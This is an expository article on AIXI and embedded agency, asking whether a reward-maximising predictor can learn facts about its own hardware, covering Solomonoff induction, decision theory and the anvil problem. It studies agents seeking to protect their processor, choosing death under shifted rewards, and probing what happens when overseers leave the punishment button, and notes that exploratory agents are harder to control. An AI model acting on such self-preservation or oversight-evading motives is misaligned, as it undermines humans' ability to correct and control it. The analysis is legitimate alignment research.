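# Can a reinforcement learner that predicts its environment learn reflective facts about its own decision procedure?

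## Reward-maximising predictors and facts about oneself

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes model-free from model-based learners. A model-free learner improves its behaviour directly or by estimating how much reward each action brings. A model-based learner first learns to predict how the world responds to actions, then uses those predictions to plan. AIXI, which Hutter (2003) sets out in full in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is the exact mathematical model of a model-based learner. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

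A reward-maximising predictor can in principle learn chess, the weather or the habits of its users. It is less clear whether it can learn about itself. The machine that produces its choices is part of the environment it has to predict. A *reflective fact* is a fact about the agent's own decision procedure: what computes it, what it will output, what would change it, or what else behaves like it.

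### The loop of action and percept

At each time step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to an action, and an environment maps a history and an action to the next percept, or to a probability distribution over possible next percepts.

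Hutter pictures the agent and environment as a pair of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its action on one shared tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on another, which the agent reads, and the cycle repeats. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations, so the environment cannot inspect or alter the agent's workings. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this picture dualistic. They think it is accurate enough for a program that plays chess or Go, but often wrong for agents in the real world, because there the environment contains the agent and computes it.

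The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can up to some last step, called the horizon. If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate how to do this, though the calculation might be long. The main difficulty is that it does not know which environment it is in.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method in 1964 for predicting a sequence whose source one does not know. Take every program that might be printing the data and give it a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

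$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and the star stands for whatever comes after $x$. When a new symbol arrives, ordinary Bayesian updating removes the programs that would have printed a different one and keeps the relative weights of the rest. If a program gives only probabilities, the update multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to that symbol.

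Suppose there are only two programs. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever, while program B is 5 bits long and prints 1110 repeatedly. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to sum to one. Both programs fit the data 111, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of A, and the predictor gives probability 0.8 to another 1. If a 0 comes instead, A is ruled out and B has probability one. Now replace B with a 5-bit program that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. Each observed 1 halves B's weight, so after 111 the odds in favour of A rise to 32 to 1.

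Leaving computing time aside, the method needs very little data to learn when it considers all programs. Hutter gives a bound for any sequence that some program prints. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave the true next symbol. The squares of these errors, summed over all time, come to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length of the shortest program for the sequence. For a shortest program of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. Each step on which the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of one half or less adds at least a quarter to the sum, so there can be fewer than 1,400 such steps in total. A similar bound holds for random sources with computable probabilities.

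The guarantee holds only if the prior gives the true world positive probability, a condition game theorists call the *grain of truth*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states the general theorem that, under this condition, the predictor's forecasts of the whole future converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities. This is true even if the world's behaviour changes over time or the world contains other agents that are learning. But Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, so the guarantee depends heavily on the hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which the prior gives positive probability.

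### The AIXI equation

AIXI puts this predictor inside a planner. Write $a$ for actions, $e$ for percepts, $r$ for the reward that a percept carries and $m$ for the horizon. At step $k$ the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs $q$ that represent possible environments. Each program takes the actions as input and prints percepts as output, and it counts only if its output matches the whole string of percepts. The percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so any program that gets them wrong contributes nothing. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The bracket holds the total reward from now until the horizon. To its left, maxima and sums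 alternate. Each sum over a percept averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The outermost step returns the action to take now. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a shorter, equivalent definition of AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, which is the weighted average of all the candidate environments.

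Because the later maxima sit inside sums over percepts, each later action in the plan can depend on what the agent has learned by then. For example, an agent might assign probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to two environment programs. In both, going left gives a reward of 0.5. Going right gives 0 in the more likely program and 1 in the other. With $n$ steps left, always going left yields $0.5n$. Going right once, and then keeping to whichever side is better, yields on average $0.2n + 0.8 \times 0.5(n-1)$, or $0.6n - 0.4$, which is higher when more than four steps remain. Genewein and colleagues describe exploration in AIXI the same way, with an agent that gets no bonus for novelty and stops experimenting once more information would not increase its expected reward.

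AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, which does not guarantee that it does well in each one. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. The good and bad actions are swapped between the two, so whichever action an agent takes first, it would receive reward 0 forever in one of them.

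The most important detail for reflective facts is that the programs take the agent's actions as input. No program has to explain the actions, and the equation contains no probability that the agent will act in one way or another. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating him. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* also objects to this barrier between agent and environment, which only sensory bits and action bits can cross, but how much self-knowledge the barrier rules out is disputed.

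AIXI is also incomputable. Leike proved that no algorithm produces guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choices, although such algorithms do exist for agents that come within any fixed margin of the best value. Hutter's substitute, AIXI*tl*, considers only policies at most $l$ bits long that use at most $t$ steps of computation per cycle. Each candidate policy outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. To exclude inflated estimates, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the candidates whose estimates it can prove never exceed their true expected reward. In every cycle it runs all of these and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by such estimates, no policy that meets the same limits and has such a proof does better. A policy that acts well but has no short enough proof is excluded. Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$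 steps, on top of a much larger one-off computation for the proofs, and $l = 100$ gives about $10^{30}$ candidates. AIXI*tl* is therefore far too slow to be one of its own candidates. Later work, such as *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), has proposed stronger computable versions.

### Four kinds of reflective fact

The question of whether an agent can know about itself combines several questions with different answers. An agent can *represent* a fact if its hypothesis class includes both worlds where the fact holds and worlds where it fails, and if the two kinds of world lead the agent to expect different things. It *learns* the fact when data shift weight towards the worlds where the fact holds. For example, a robot might move about a laboratory while a program on a grey computer under a bench steers it.

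It is a fact of *embodiment* that this grey computer computes the robot's choices. To represent it, the agent needs hypotheses that contain the computer as a physical object and connect what happens inside it to the agent's own actions. The agent can easily learn that the two are correlated. Suppose the computer has a light that shows each left-or-right decision, and the robot's camera can see it. A hypothesis that treats the light as a coin toss loses half its weight each time the light matches the action, while a hypothesis that they always agree loses none. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, it catches up after 20 matches. But the agent would see the same matches if the computer only displayed decisions made elsewhere. To distinguish the two cases, it needs other evidence, such as a look at the code or the results of tampering with the machine.

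A reflective fact can also be a *self-prediction*, such as that the robot will turn left at the next door. Representing one requires a self-model, which is a probability distribution over the agent's own future actions. AIXI has no such distribution and instead takes a maximum over the available actions at each future step. In a sense this predicts its later choices, since it assumes that it will always take the best available action, but the assumption is built in and would not change even if its history were full of departures from the plan. An agent with a self-model can learn from its record as any observer could, and it succeeds when its predicted probabilities match what its policy does. Everitt and colleagues also require that the self-model never give an action probability zero, because the agent could then not work out what would follow if it took that action.

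The robot is *vulnerable* because coffee in the grey computer, or an edit to its memory, would change what it chooses afterwards. A hypothesis that represents this must let later actions depend on the physical state of the machine. An environment program in the AIXI equation cannot do so directly, because it receives the actions and does not produce them; at most it can stop them from having any effect. Vulnerability is also hard to learn about. The robot can learn from mild damage if it overheats now and then and notices that it steers badly on those days, but it cannot learn from fatal damage. Hutter considered a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good, with too little time to find out that it should have recharged. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch. Everitt and colleagues make the more general point that an agent needs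 an accurate model of its own functioning to check, repair or upgrade itself.

The remaining kind is *correlation*, where another agent's choice varies with one's own. A second robot in another building may run the same program, or, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, a robot with a different design may have arrived at a similar strategy because it faced a similar task. To represent the correlation, the agent's expectation of the other's move must depend on its own move. One way to achieve this is a joint model, a single probability distribution over actions and percepts, in which an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. To learn the correlation from behaviour alone, the agent must vary its own actions. If both robots have always cooperated, "the other always cooperates" fits the record just as well as "the other does what I do", and is probably the shorter program.

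An agent can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Someone who remembers their habits well can predict their own choices without knowing that a brain produces them. Similarly, the robot might know every circuit of the grey computer but be unable to predict which way it will turn, because working that out would take longer than turning.

### Two decision rules and a game against a copy

Knowledge of a correlation makes a difference only if the agent's rule for choosing takes account of it. Philosophers have two main rules, which part ways on this point. Everitt and colleagues define both with a hidden state $s$, meaning anything the agent cannot see that may influence both its action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows. With $u(e)$ for the utility of a percept, *evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the action that maximises

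$$\sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

and *causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_e P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The formulas differ in one factor. An EDT agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state $s$ on the evidence of its action. The "do" in CDT means that the agent imagines the action being set from outside, independently of its usual causes, so the action provides no evidence about $s$ and only its effects count.

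Neither EDT nor CDT always agrees with common sense. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, and would do so even if the predictor were right just 50.1 percent of the time. CDT recommends taking both, since the money is already in place. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured taking one. In another case, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can stroke a kitten. EDT advises against it because stroking is evidence of infection, whereas CDT gives no reason to abstain because stroking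 does not cause infection.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma the hidden state is another mind. An agent and an exact copy of it each choose to cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communication. In the version that Heighn, in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes, both players know that they reason in the same way. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, the agent receives:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
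|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Let $c$ be the probability that the twin cooperates. Under CDT, $c$ stays the same whichever action the agent considers, because neither player's action affects the other's. Cooperating is worth $3c$, and defecting is worth $4c + (1-c)$, or $3c + 1$. Defecting is therefore worth one point more, whatever $c$ is. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

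Under EDT, the probability that the copy cooperates depends on the agent's own action. If the agent cooperates, so does its copy, and the agent gets 3. If it defects, so does its copy, and it gets 1. An EDT agent therefore cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and matches the agent's choice with probability $p$, whichever choice that is, then cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $4(1-p) + p$, so cooperating is better whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A defender of CDT can accept this arithmetic and still say that, with the other player's choice held fixed, each player would get one more point by defecting.

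The AIXI equation has the causal form. The weights of its environment programs depend on the history but, like $P(s)$ in the formula for CDT, not on the action under consideration. This alone does not determine how AIXI would play against a copy of itself, since one of the programs consistent with the history might take the agent's action as input and output the same move for the copy.

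## What AIXI can and cannot believe about the machine that runs it

The environment programs in the AIXI equation take the agent's actions as input. A program can simulate stars, people and computers in any detail, but no physical object in its simulated world produces those actions. If the robot's grey computer runs AIXI, no world that AIXI considers includes the fact that this computer makes the robot's choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger pressed this well-known objection in posts and comments around 2014.

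In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger reports Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI's reliance on Solomonoff induction makes it unsuitable for real-world agents. In a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, Bensinger objects that AIXI connects its experience to its hypotheses by a single rigid rule, which treats its percepts as whatever the hypothesized program prints. AIXI can be unsure which program is running, but not where in the simulated world its own computation takes place.

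*Embedded Agency* (2019) draws the same contrast with two characters. Alexei, who is playing a video game, treats the universe as a function and looks for the input that gives the best output. Emmy has no such function because she lives inside her world, and her choice is part of what she is reasoning about. AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, like Alexei, but if someone built it, it would be part of its environment, like Emmy.

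### Memory struck by a cosmic ray

Xia's first answer is that AIXI only lacks data. Hutter's equations do not restrict what the percepts contain, so engineers could add a scanner that reports a 0 or a 1 for each of the computer's transistors. With enough readings, AIXI would learn how the memory's contents correlate with what it sees and does. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings, but replies that it would still assume that its future actions will come from correct updating on its present memories.

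Soares gave the example of a cosmic ray striking the chip that runs AIXI. AIXI may find that the bits on the chip match the results of its own induction, but it would not pay a penny to stop the ray from flipping them, because as far as it can tell, the chip does not carry out the induction.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left, and at each step the right-hand door gives a reward of 1 and the left-hand door gives nothing. With probability 0.1, a cosmic ray will hit the memory before the next step and make the robot take the left-hand door every time. A shield would prevent this but reduce the total reward by 1. An outside observer would calculate an expected reward of 900 (0.9 × 1,000) without the shield and 999 with it. AIXI wrongly assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step, even after a ray hit. It therefore expects a reward of 1,000 without the shield and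 declines it.

AIXI does not make this mistake about damage in general. Bensinger asked three AIXI researchers for comments and posted their replies anonymously. One considered a change at step 718 that gives action $a_1$ the effect $a_2$ used to have. The changed environment is still computable, so AIXI would believe it had chosen $a_1$, see the wrong arm move, and learn to send the other command. It could learn about any computable distortion of its sensors in the same way.

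The problem arises only from damage upstream of the output, in the parts that store the history and pick the action. Orseau and Ring (2012) responded in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* by changing the framework so that the environment computes the whole agent.

### A simulation of the robot

The most persistent defender of AIXI in the 2014 discussions was a commenter called Cyan. Solomonoff induction gives weight to every computable world, and some of those worlds contain a simulated robot much like the real one, down to the waste heat of its processor. A human scientist could work out that the robot's computer makes its decisions. If Solomonoff induction could not, then human learning would have to do something that no program can do, which Cyan found hard to believe. Xia argues similarly in the dialogue that if a reasoner that knows it is physical predicts better than its rivals, AIXI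 will eventually give that reasoner's program most of the weight.

Cyan then tried to describe the winning hypothesis in detail, for a robot whose motherboard has sensors on its input pins, actuators on its output pins, and a box in between that does the induction. The hypothesis is a physics simulation of the robot and the room, with a computable approximation in place of the box. When AIXI supplies an action, the hypothesis sets the voltage on the simulated robot's output wire to match, runs the physics forward, and returns the next percept from the input wire. Then it waits for another action. Whatever the simulated processor computes never reaches the output wire, because the next action from outside overrides it. Cyan then conceded that there was a boundary after all.

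The boundary leads to odd predictions. If a laser cutter slices the simulated robot in two between the input wire and the output wire, the output wire still carries AIXI's next choice, whereas in an ordinary physics simulation it would carry no signal.

There are also programs without the override, in which the simulated processor drives the output wire by itself. They fit the data for as long as the simulated processor makes the same choices as the real one. But such a program returns the same percepts whichever action AIXI is considering, so it cannot favour one action over another. Say that it has weight $w$ and predicts a total reward of $C$, while the remaining hypotheses together predict $V(a)$ for action $a$. AIXI then maximises

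$$wC + (1-w)\,V(a)$$

and the best action is the same for every $w$ below 1. Even with 99 percent of the weight on a world where the grey computer drives the robot, AIXI would choose exactly as if that world had no weight at all. So Cyan was right that Solomonoff induction can favour a program that describes the robot correctly. The planner just has no use for it.

Cyan later wondered whether the equation could be read another way, so that AIXI would drop every branch of its plan where the action differs from the simulated processor's output. An environment program can come close to this by stopping its output once it receives an action that the simulated processor would not have produced. It then adds no reward on those branches, which tilts AIXI towards the predicted action. This is a strange reason to favor that action, because in this world AIXI is free to choose differently, and the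 penalty for doing so is that its percepts end.

Wyeth and Hutter trace this to the fact that AIXI does not draw its actions from the distribution that represents its beliefs. This also makes AIXI harder to compute than any environment it considers. In a model that also predicted actions, the robot's choices would be part of the data to explain.

### Hypotheses in which the output stops counting

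Another commenter, V_V, thought that Bensinger and Soares had underestimated the hypothesis class. Some environment programs let AIXI's actions control the robot up to a certain point, then hand control to a subroutine inside the simulated world. An event such as a cosmic ray hitting the chip could trigger the handover. AIXI would then have a reason to protect the subroutine, because its later rewards would depend on what the subroutine does. These programs are computable, so AIXI gives them some weight. They come close to representing vulnerability, although in them AIXI's later choices stop having any effect rather than changing.

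Whether these hypotheses change AIXI's choice depends on how much weight they get. In the example of the two doors, let $p$ be the probability of a world where AIXI's output stops counting once the ray hits. Going without the shield is then worth $1{,}000 - 100p$, so AIXI buys the shield if $p$ is above 0.01. If there are only two hypotheses, one with the handover and one without, $p$ exceeds 0.01 only if the handover takes no more than six extra bits to write down. Critics of V_V's argument expected it to take many more, because the subroutine has to resemble AIXI, which no program can match exactly. The longer the record of AIXI's behaviour, the closer and more complicated the approximation must be.

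Cyan instead expected a world without exemptions to have the shorter program, because a program that exempts one lump of matter from ordinary physics needs extra bits to single it out. A reply in the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI* was that every program to which AIXI gives serious weight has to single out that lump anyway, since it is where the actions go in and the percepts come out. This reply seems right for programs that respond to AIXI's actions, which are the only ones that affect its choices. Such a program already has code for inserting actions, and it would need more code to switch the insertion off.

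Ordinary hypotheses predict what happens after the machine has changed as well as handover hypotheses do, provided that the robot's record of its own actions is accurate. Correct predictions therefore don't give handover hypotheses the extra weight that V_V expected. Suppose the ray hits, the robot goes left, and the record now contains the action "left". The handover hypothesis attributes that action to the subroutine, while the ordinary hypothesis attributes it to AIXI's choice. Both give the same probability to what the camera shows next, and AIXI never scores a hypothesis on how well it predicted the action. The odds between them therefore stay the same as in the prior, however many times the chip fails and recovers. An agent with a self-model could notice that it steers badly on hot days, but AIXI learns only what effects its recorded actions have.

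One commenter proposed a related test. AIXI notices a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It suspects that BRAIN actually moves the robot, so it makes a trivial change to BRAIN that should cause the two outputs to differ on some unimportant step. If the suspicion proves correct, AIXI can then improve BRAIN's hardware. Bensinger thought the scenario reasonable, but replied that AIXI would always treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy its own input or output. The commenter answered that AIXI could still expect its output to stop affecting its input, which would be reason enough to be careful.

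Neither of them worked out what the test would show. If BRAIN runs AIXI, then the altered BRAIN makes an altered choice, the record shows that choice as AIXI's own, and the two outputs still match perfectly. They would differ only if the change lay between the record and the motors. So the data would fit the hypothesis that BRAIN copies AIXI's choices no matter what anyone does to it, when in fact BRAIN produces those choices.

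### Death and the anvil

The dispute is nicknamed the anvil problem after a cruder example, in which a robot running AIXI lets an anvil fall on its own head as an experiment. According to Bensinger, the robot does this because AIXI expects to keep having percepts whatever it does, and so rules out its own death.

This is too strong as a claim about the hypothesis class. Some programs print for a while, then run forever without printing more, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can exclude them all. The predictor's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Suppose programs with 0.9 of the weight predict that the agent will survive the anvil and receive a reward of 0.6 per step, and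 programs with the remaining 0.1 print nothing more. Over $n$ steps, dropping the anvil is worth $0.9 \times 0.6n = 0.54n$, while leaving it alone is worth $0.6n$.

The anonymous researcher made the same point informally, saying that to AIXI there is no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving the observation "black" forever with a fixed, low reward. The 2016 paper proves that the two descriptions of death are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, if the reward after death is zero. It also proves that an agent that knows its environment will therefore seek death if the designers move the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. A living reward of 0.6 becomes −0.4, while death still counts as 0, which is now the best possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the behaviour of an agent certain to survive until the horizon.

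Bensinger argues that AIXI would not think death likely enough to avoid it. A program that reproduces the past and then halts is longer than one that carries on, because halting takes an extra instruction that the data have never required. Xia objects that a predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever, so it can foresee an endless blank. Bensinger accepts this example but replies that a robot's history before it walks off a cliff doesn't follow such a steady pattern. It has ups and downs, and every punishment in it has eventually stopped. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, but has little reason to conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

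But AIXI can learn from more than its own rewards. Its cameras, motors and reward sensors are all part of the environment. A robot that has watched an anvil flatten a spare camera, and seen that camera's picture go black, has evidence about what an anvil would do to the camera it is using. It can likewise learn that a crushed motor no longer moves anything. The remaining case is an anvil that destroys only the processor and leaves the input and output wires intact. The simplest programs would still place AIXI's choices on the output wire, so AIXI would expect to carry on as usual.

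Xia proposes training AIXI to fear danger by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil or goes near a volcano. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may not include exotic dangers. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and, having known only small, brief punishments, jump to find out. It would notice that punishments come when human hands approach a button, and would want to know what happens when the humans are away. Punishing every approach to a cliff would also make the robot useless for rescuing mountain climbers. These replies don't refute Xia's weaker claim that training could make AIXI avoid many dangers without any idea of what death is, but such training would give it no reason to avoid dangers that nobody thought to punish.

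The researcher and V_V both said that the anvil problem has little to do with self-knowledge. Any agent that learns by trial and error, humans included, may do something fatal before it has learned better. V_V pointed out that the optimality results for AIXI had always required *ergodicity*, which roughly means that no mistake is permanent. Bensinger answered that people get around the problem by treating themselves as one mind among many. They see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can draw this conclusion about its camera and motors, but it would need the handover hypotheses to draw it about its processor, and those hypotheses can gain no support from the robot's own record.

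Although AIXI explores too much in the anvil example, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that it can also explore too little and so keep the bias of a bad prior indefinitely. If AIXI starts out convinced that opening its own case is disastrous, it may never open it, and so never find out whether this is true. The paper proposes adding an exploration component or making the agent optimistic about what it has not tried. The anonymous researcher warned that more exploratory versions would be much harder to control, and suggested that a pessimistic AIXI might be easy to control and still very capable. Pessimism looks like the better policy when exploring could destroy the agent, though it leaves the agent more ignorant about itself.

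### Two games about the agent's own hardware

Soares devised two games in which an agent's physical implementation affects its score. He used AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI, because a large enough world could contain a machine that runs it.

The Precommitment game takes place in a small grid world with two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. A second robot, Omega, stands in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player scores the value of whatever the robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will give up its cargo if the player's robot credibly commits to handing over the \$1 in return. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it checks that the first eight registers, or memory slots, of the robot's computer hold a fixed pattern of code that will drop the \$1 on the third step and then do nothing until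 the step ends. Omega drops its own cargo on that step, which leaves the player's robot just enough time to pick it up on the fourth and carry it home on the fifth.

A short hand-written program wins this game every time, but AIXI*tl* never wins, even if the game repeats forever and the robot can read Omega's code. AIXI*tl* controls only its output register, and none of its actions can rewrite the registers that hold its program. Omega's demand concerns those program registers, so AIXI*tl* cannot meet it even by accident.

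The obvious objection is that the game tests the machine's wiring, not its program. Any robot needs a component that turns the program's output into movements. If that component had no command for "move right", no program could move the robot right, however intelligent it was. In this game, the component has no command for "write to my own registers". Soares replied that if engineers added one, the machine might stop being AIXI*tl* after its first step, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* would no longer apply to it. It might also overwrite itself with something useless long before it learned what Omega wanted.

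One commenter found a way around this in which the robot saves a backup of its current state, runs whatever program AIXI*tl* has written, and then reloads the backup. Omega's rules appear to allow this, because the last of the eight registers may run any code once the wait is over. AIXI*tl* would treat the whole robot as an external device, with the robot's configuration as the observation and a new configuration as the action. It could then learn to collect the \$100 without learning that the device also runs AIXI*tl*. So the outcome of the game is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The game does establish Soares's narrower claim that an AIXI*tl* built inside a world is not superior to every other agent with the same limits on length and time.

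In the HeatingUp game the robot can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The robot's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Robot exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Working out how to exploit Omega takes a lot of computation, which heats the robot. A wary Omega measures the temperature and defects if the robot is hot. An agent that understood this would avoid heavy computation, cooperate, and get 2. AIXI*tl* runs its enormous set of candidate policies in every cycle and has no way to pause, so its robot is always hot and it always gets 1.

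The objection about wiring applies here too, since none of the machine's actions control the heat it produces. People cannot cool their brains by an act of will either, though they can sit in ice water. If the robot had a switch for a powerful enough fan, AIXI*tl* could discover by trial that Omega cooperates when the fan is on. Without the fan, the robot is equally hot in every round, so AIXI*tl* also could not tell from experience whether Omega reacts to heat or always defects.

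### Where the limits lie

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice, according to a comment by Cole Wyeth under *The Problem with AIXI*. In Hutter's view, an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people can see their own hands when they write. AIXI may not look for patterns in its own action bits, but it will look for patterns in their visible results, and so will arrive at a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the action bits.

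The arguments on both sides lead close to that exception. AIXI can learn about anything between its output and its next percept, including its camera, its motors, crossed wires and a chip whose contents always match its decisions. It can learn how these things break if it has seen similar things break and has itself survived.

AIXI can represent other facts without ever having evidence for them. One is that a particular untried act, unlike anything it has seen, would be fatal. Another is that its output would no longer take effect if someone altered the chip. AIXI's beliefs about such facts depend on its prior, so a designer who wanted it to be careful would have to build the caution into that prior.

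AIXI cannot usefully represent the fact that the chip is selecting the action it is now considering. A program that simulates the chip must either replace the chip's output with AIXI's action or give that action no effect. If it replaces the output, damage to the chip does not impair AIXI's choices in the simulation. If the action has no effect, all actions look equally good to AIXI, including the one that would have protected the chip.

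## Predictors that can include themselves among their hypotheses

The fact that the grey computer selects AIXI's actions is not useful to AIXI. A second robot in another building should be easier to learn about, because its choices are part of the environment that AIXI predicts. If the second robot runs an ordinary program, AIXI's hypothesis class includes that program and the convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction applies. The theorem does not apply if the second robot runs AIXI, because no program computes AIXI's choices.

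### A sequence that defeats its predictor

For any program that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s, a slightly longer program can print a sequence that the predictor cannot learn. At each step, the longer program runs the predictor on the symbols printed so far. It prints 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the true next symbol a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has seen.

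Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use such a sequence to prove that no program computes Solomonoff induction. Suppose one did. Then the contrary sequence $z$ would also come from a program, of length $\ell$ say, with prior weight $w = 2^{-\ell}$. The probability of the first $t$ symbols could never fall below $w$, because this program prints all of them. But each new symbol at least halves the probability of the string so far, which gives

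$$2^{-t} \;\ge\; \xi(z_1\ldots z_t) \;\ge\; w$$

for every $t$. If the program is 100 bits long, the two bounds contradict each other from the 101st symbol on.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, adapt the argument to an agent that acts. Their environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. If a program computed AIXI's choices, another program could compute this environment, so the environment would have some positive prior weight $w$. AIXI would receive a reward of 0 at every step and learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, the value it expects from that policy would eventually drop below $w$. But departing would still be worth at least $w$, because the environment gives a reward of 1 forever after a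 departure and its weight would not have fallen. AIXI would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible, so no program can compute its choices.

A stronger class of hypotheses does not solve the problem. Solomonoff induction requires knowing which programs will never print another symbol, and that takes a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that halting oracles answer questions only about machines that have no halting oracle. If the hypotheses could use a halting oracle too, the predictor would need a stronger device than theirs, and so would again be missing from its own class of hypotheses.

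### How far AIXI is from computable

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A program approximates a number *from below* if it prints rising estimates that approach the number, without giving a bound on the remaining error. A number is *limit computable* if some program's estimates approach it, even if they rise and fall along the way. An ordinary computer cannot approximate a number that isn't limit computable, so Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable.

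A program can approximate from below the total weight that Solomonoff induction gives to a string. It runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of length $\ell$ finishes printing the string. The mixture of environments in AIXI can also be approximated from below. A forecast of the next symbol is harder to approximate, because it is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far give 111 a weight of 4/32 and 1110 a weight of 1/32, so the forecast for 0 after 111 is 0.25. If the next program found is 5 bits long, the forecast rises to 0.4 if that program prints 1110 and falls to 0.2 if it prints 1111. Forecasts are therefore limit computable, but no program approximates them all from below.

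Leike and Hutter give two reasons why AIXI is not even limit computable. One is that two actions may tie for the highest value. The action with the higher estimated value may then keep changing forever, so a program that always picks that action may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than $\varepsilon/2$, which happens only finitely often because the estimates converge.

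The other reason concerns agents with an infinite horizon. The original definition of their value counts rewards only in futures that never end. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the first action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the second gives a tiny reward and the world continues without further reward. Under the original definition, the second action has the higher value. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that also counts rewards received before the world ends. With this change, an agent within any fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

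These approximate agents do not fit into AIXI's hypothesis class either. For some universal machines, they solve problems that no ordinary program can solve, so the class contains no program for an environment that includes one of them. The convergence theorem does not cover the case where two AIXIs interact.

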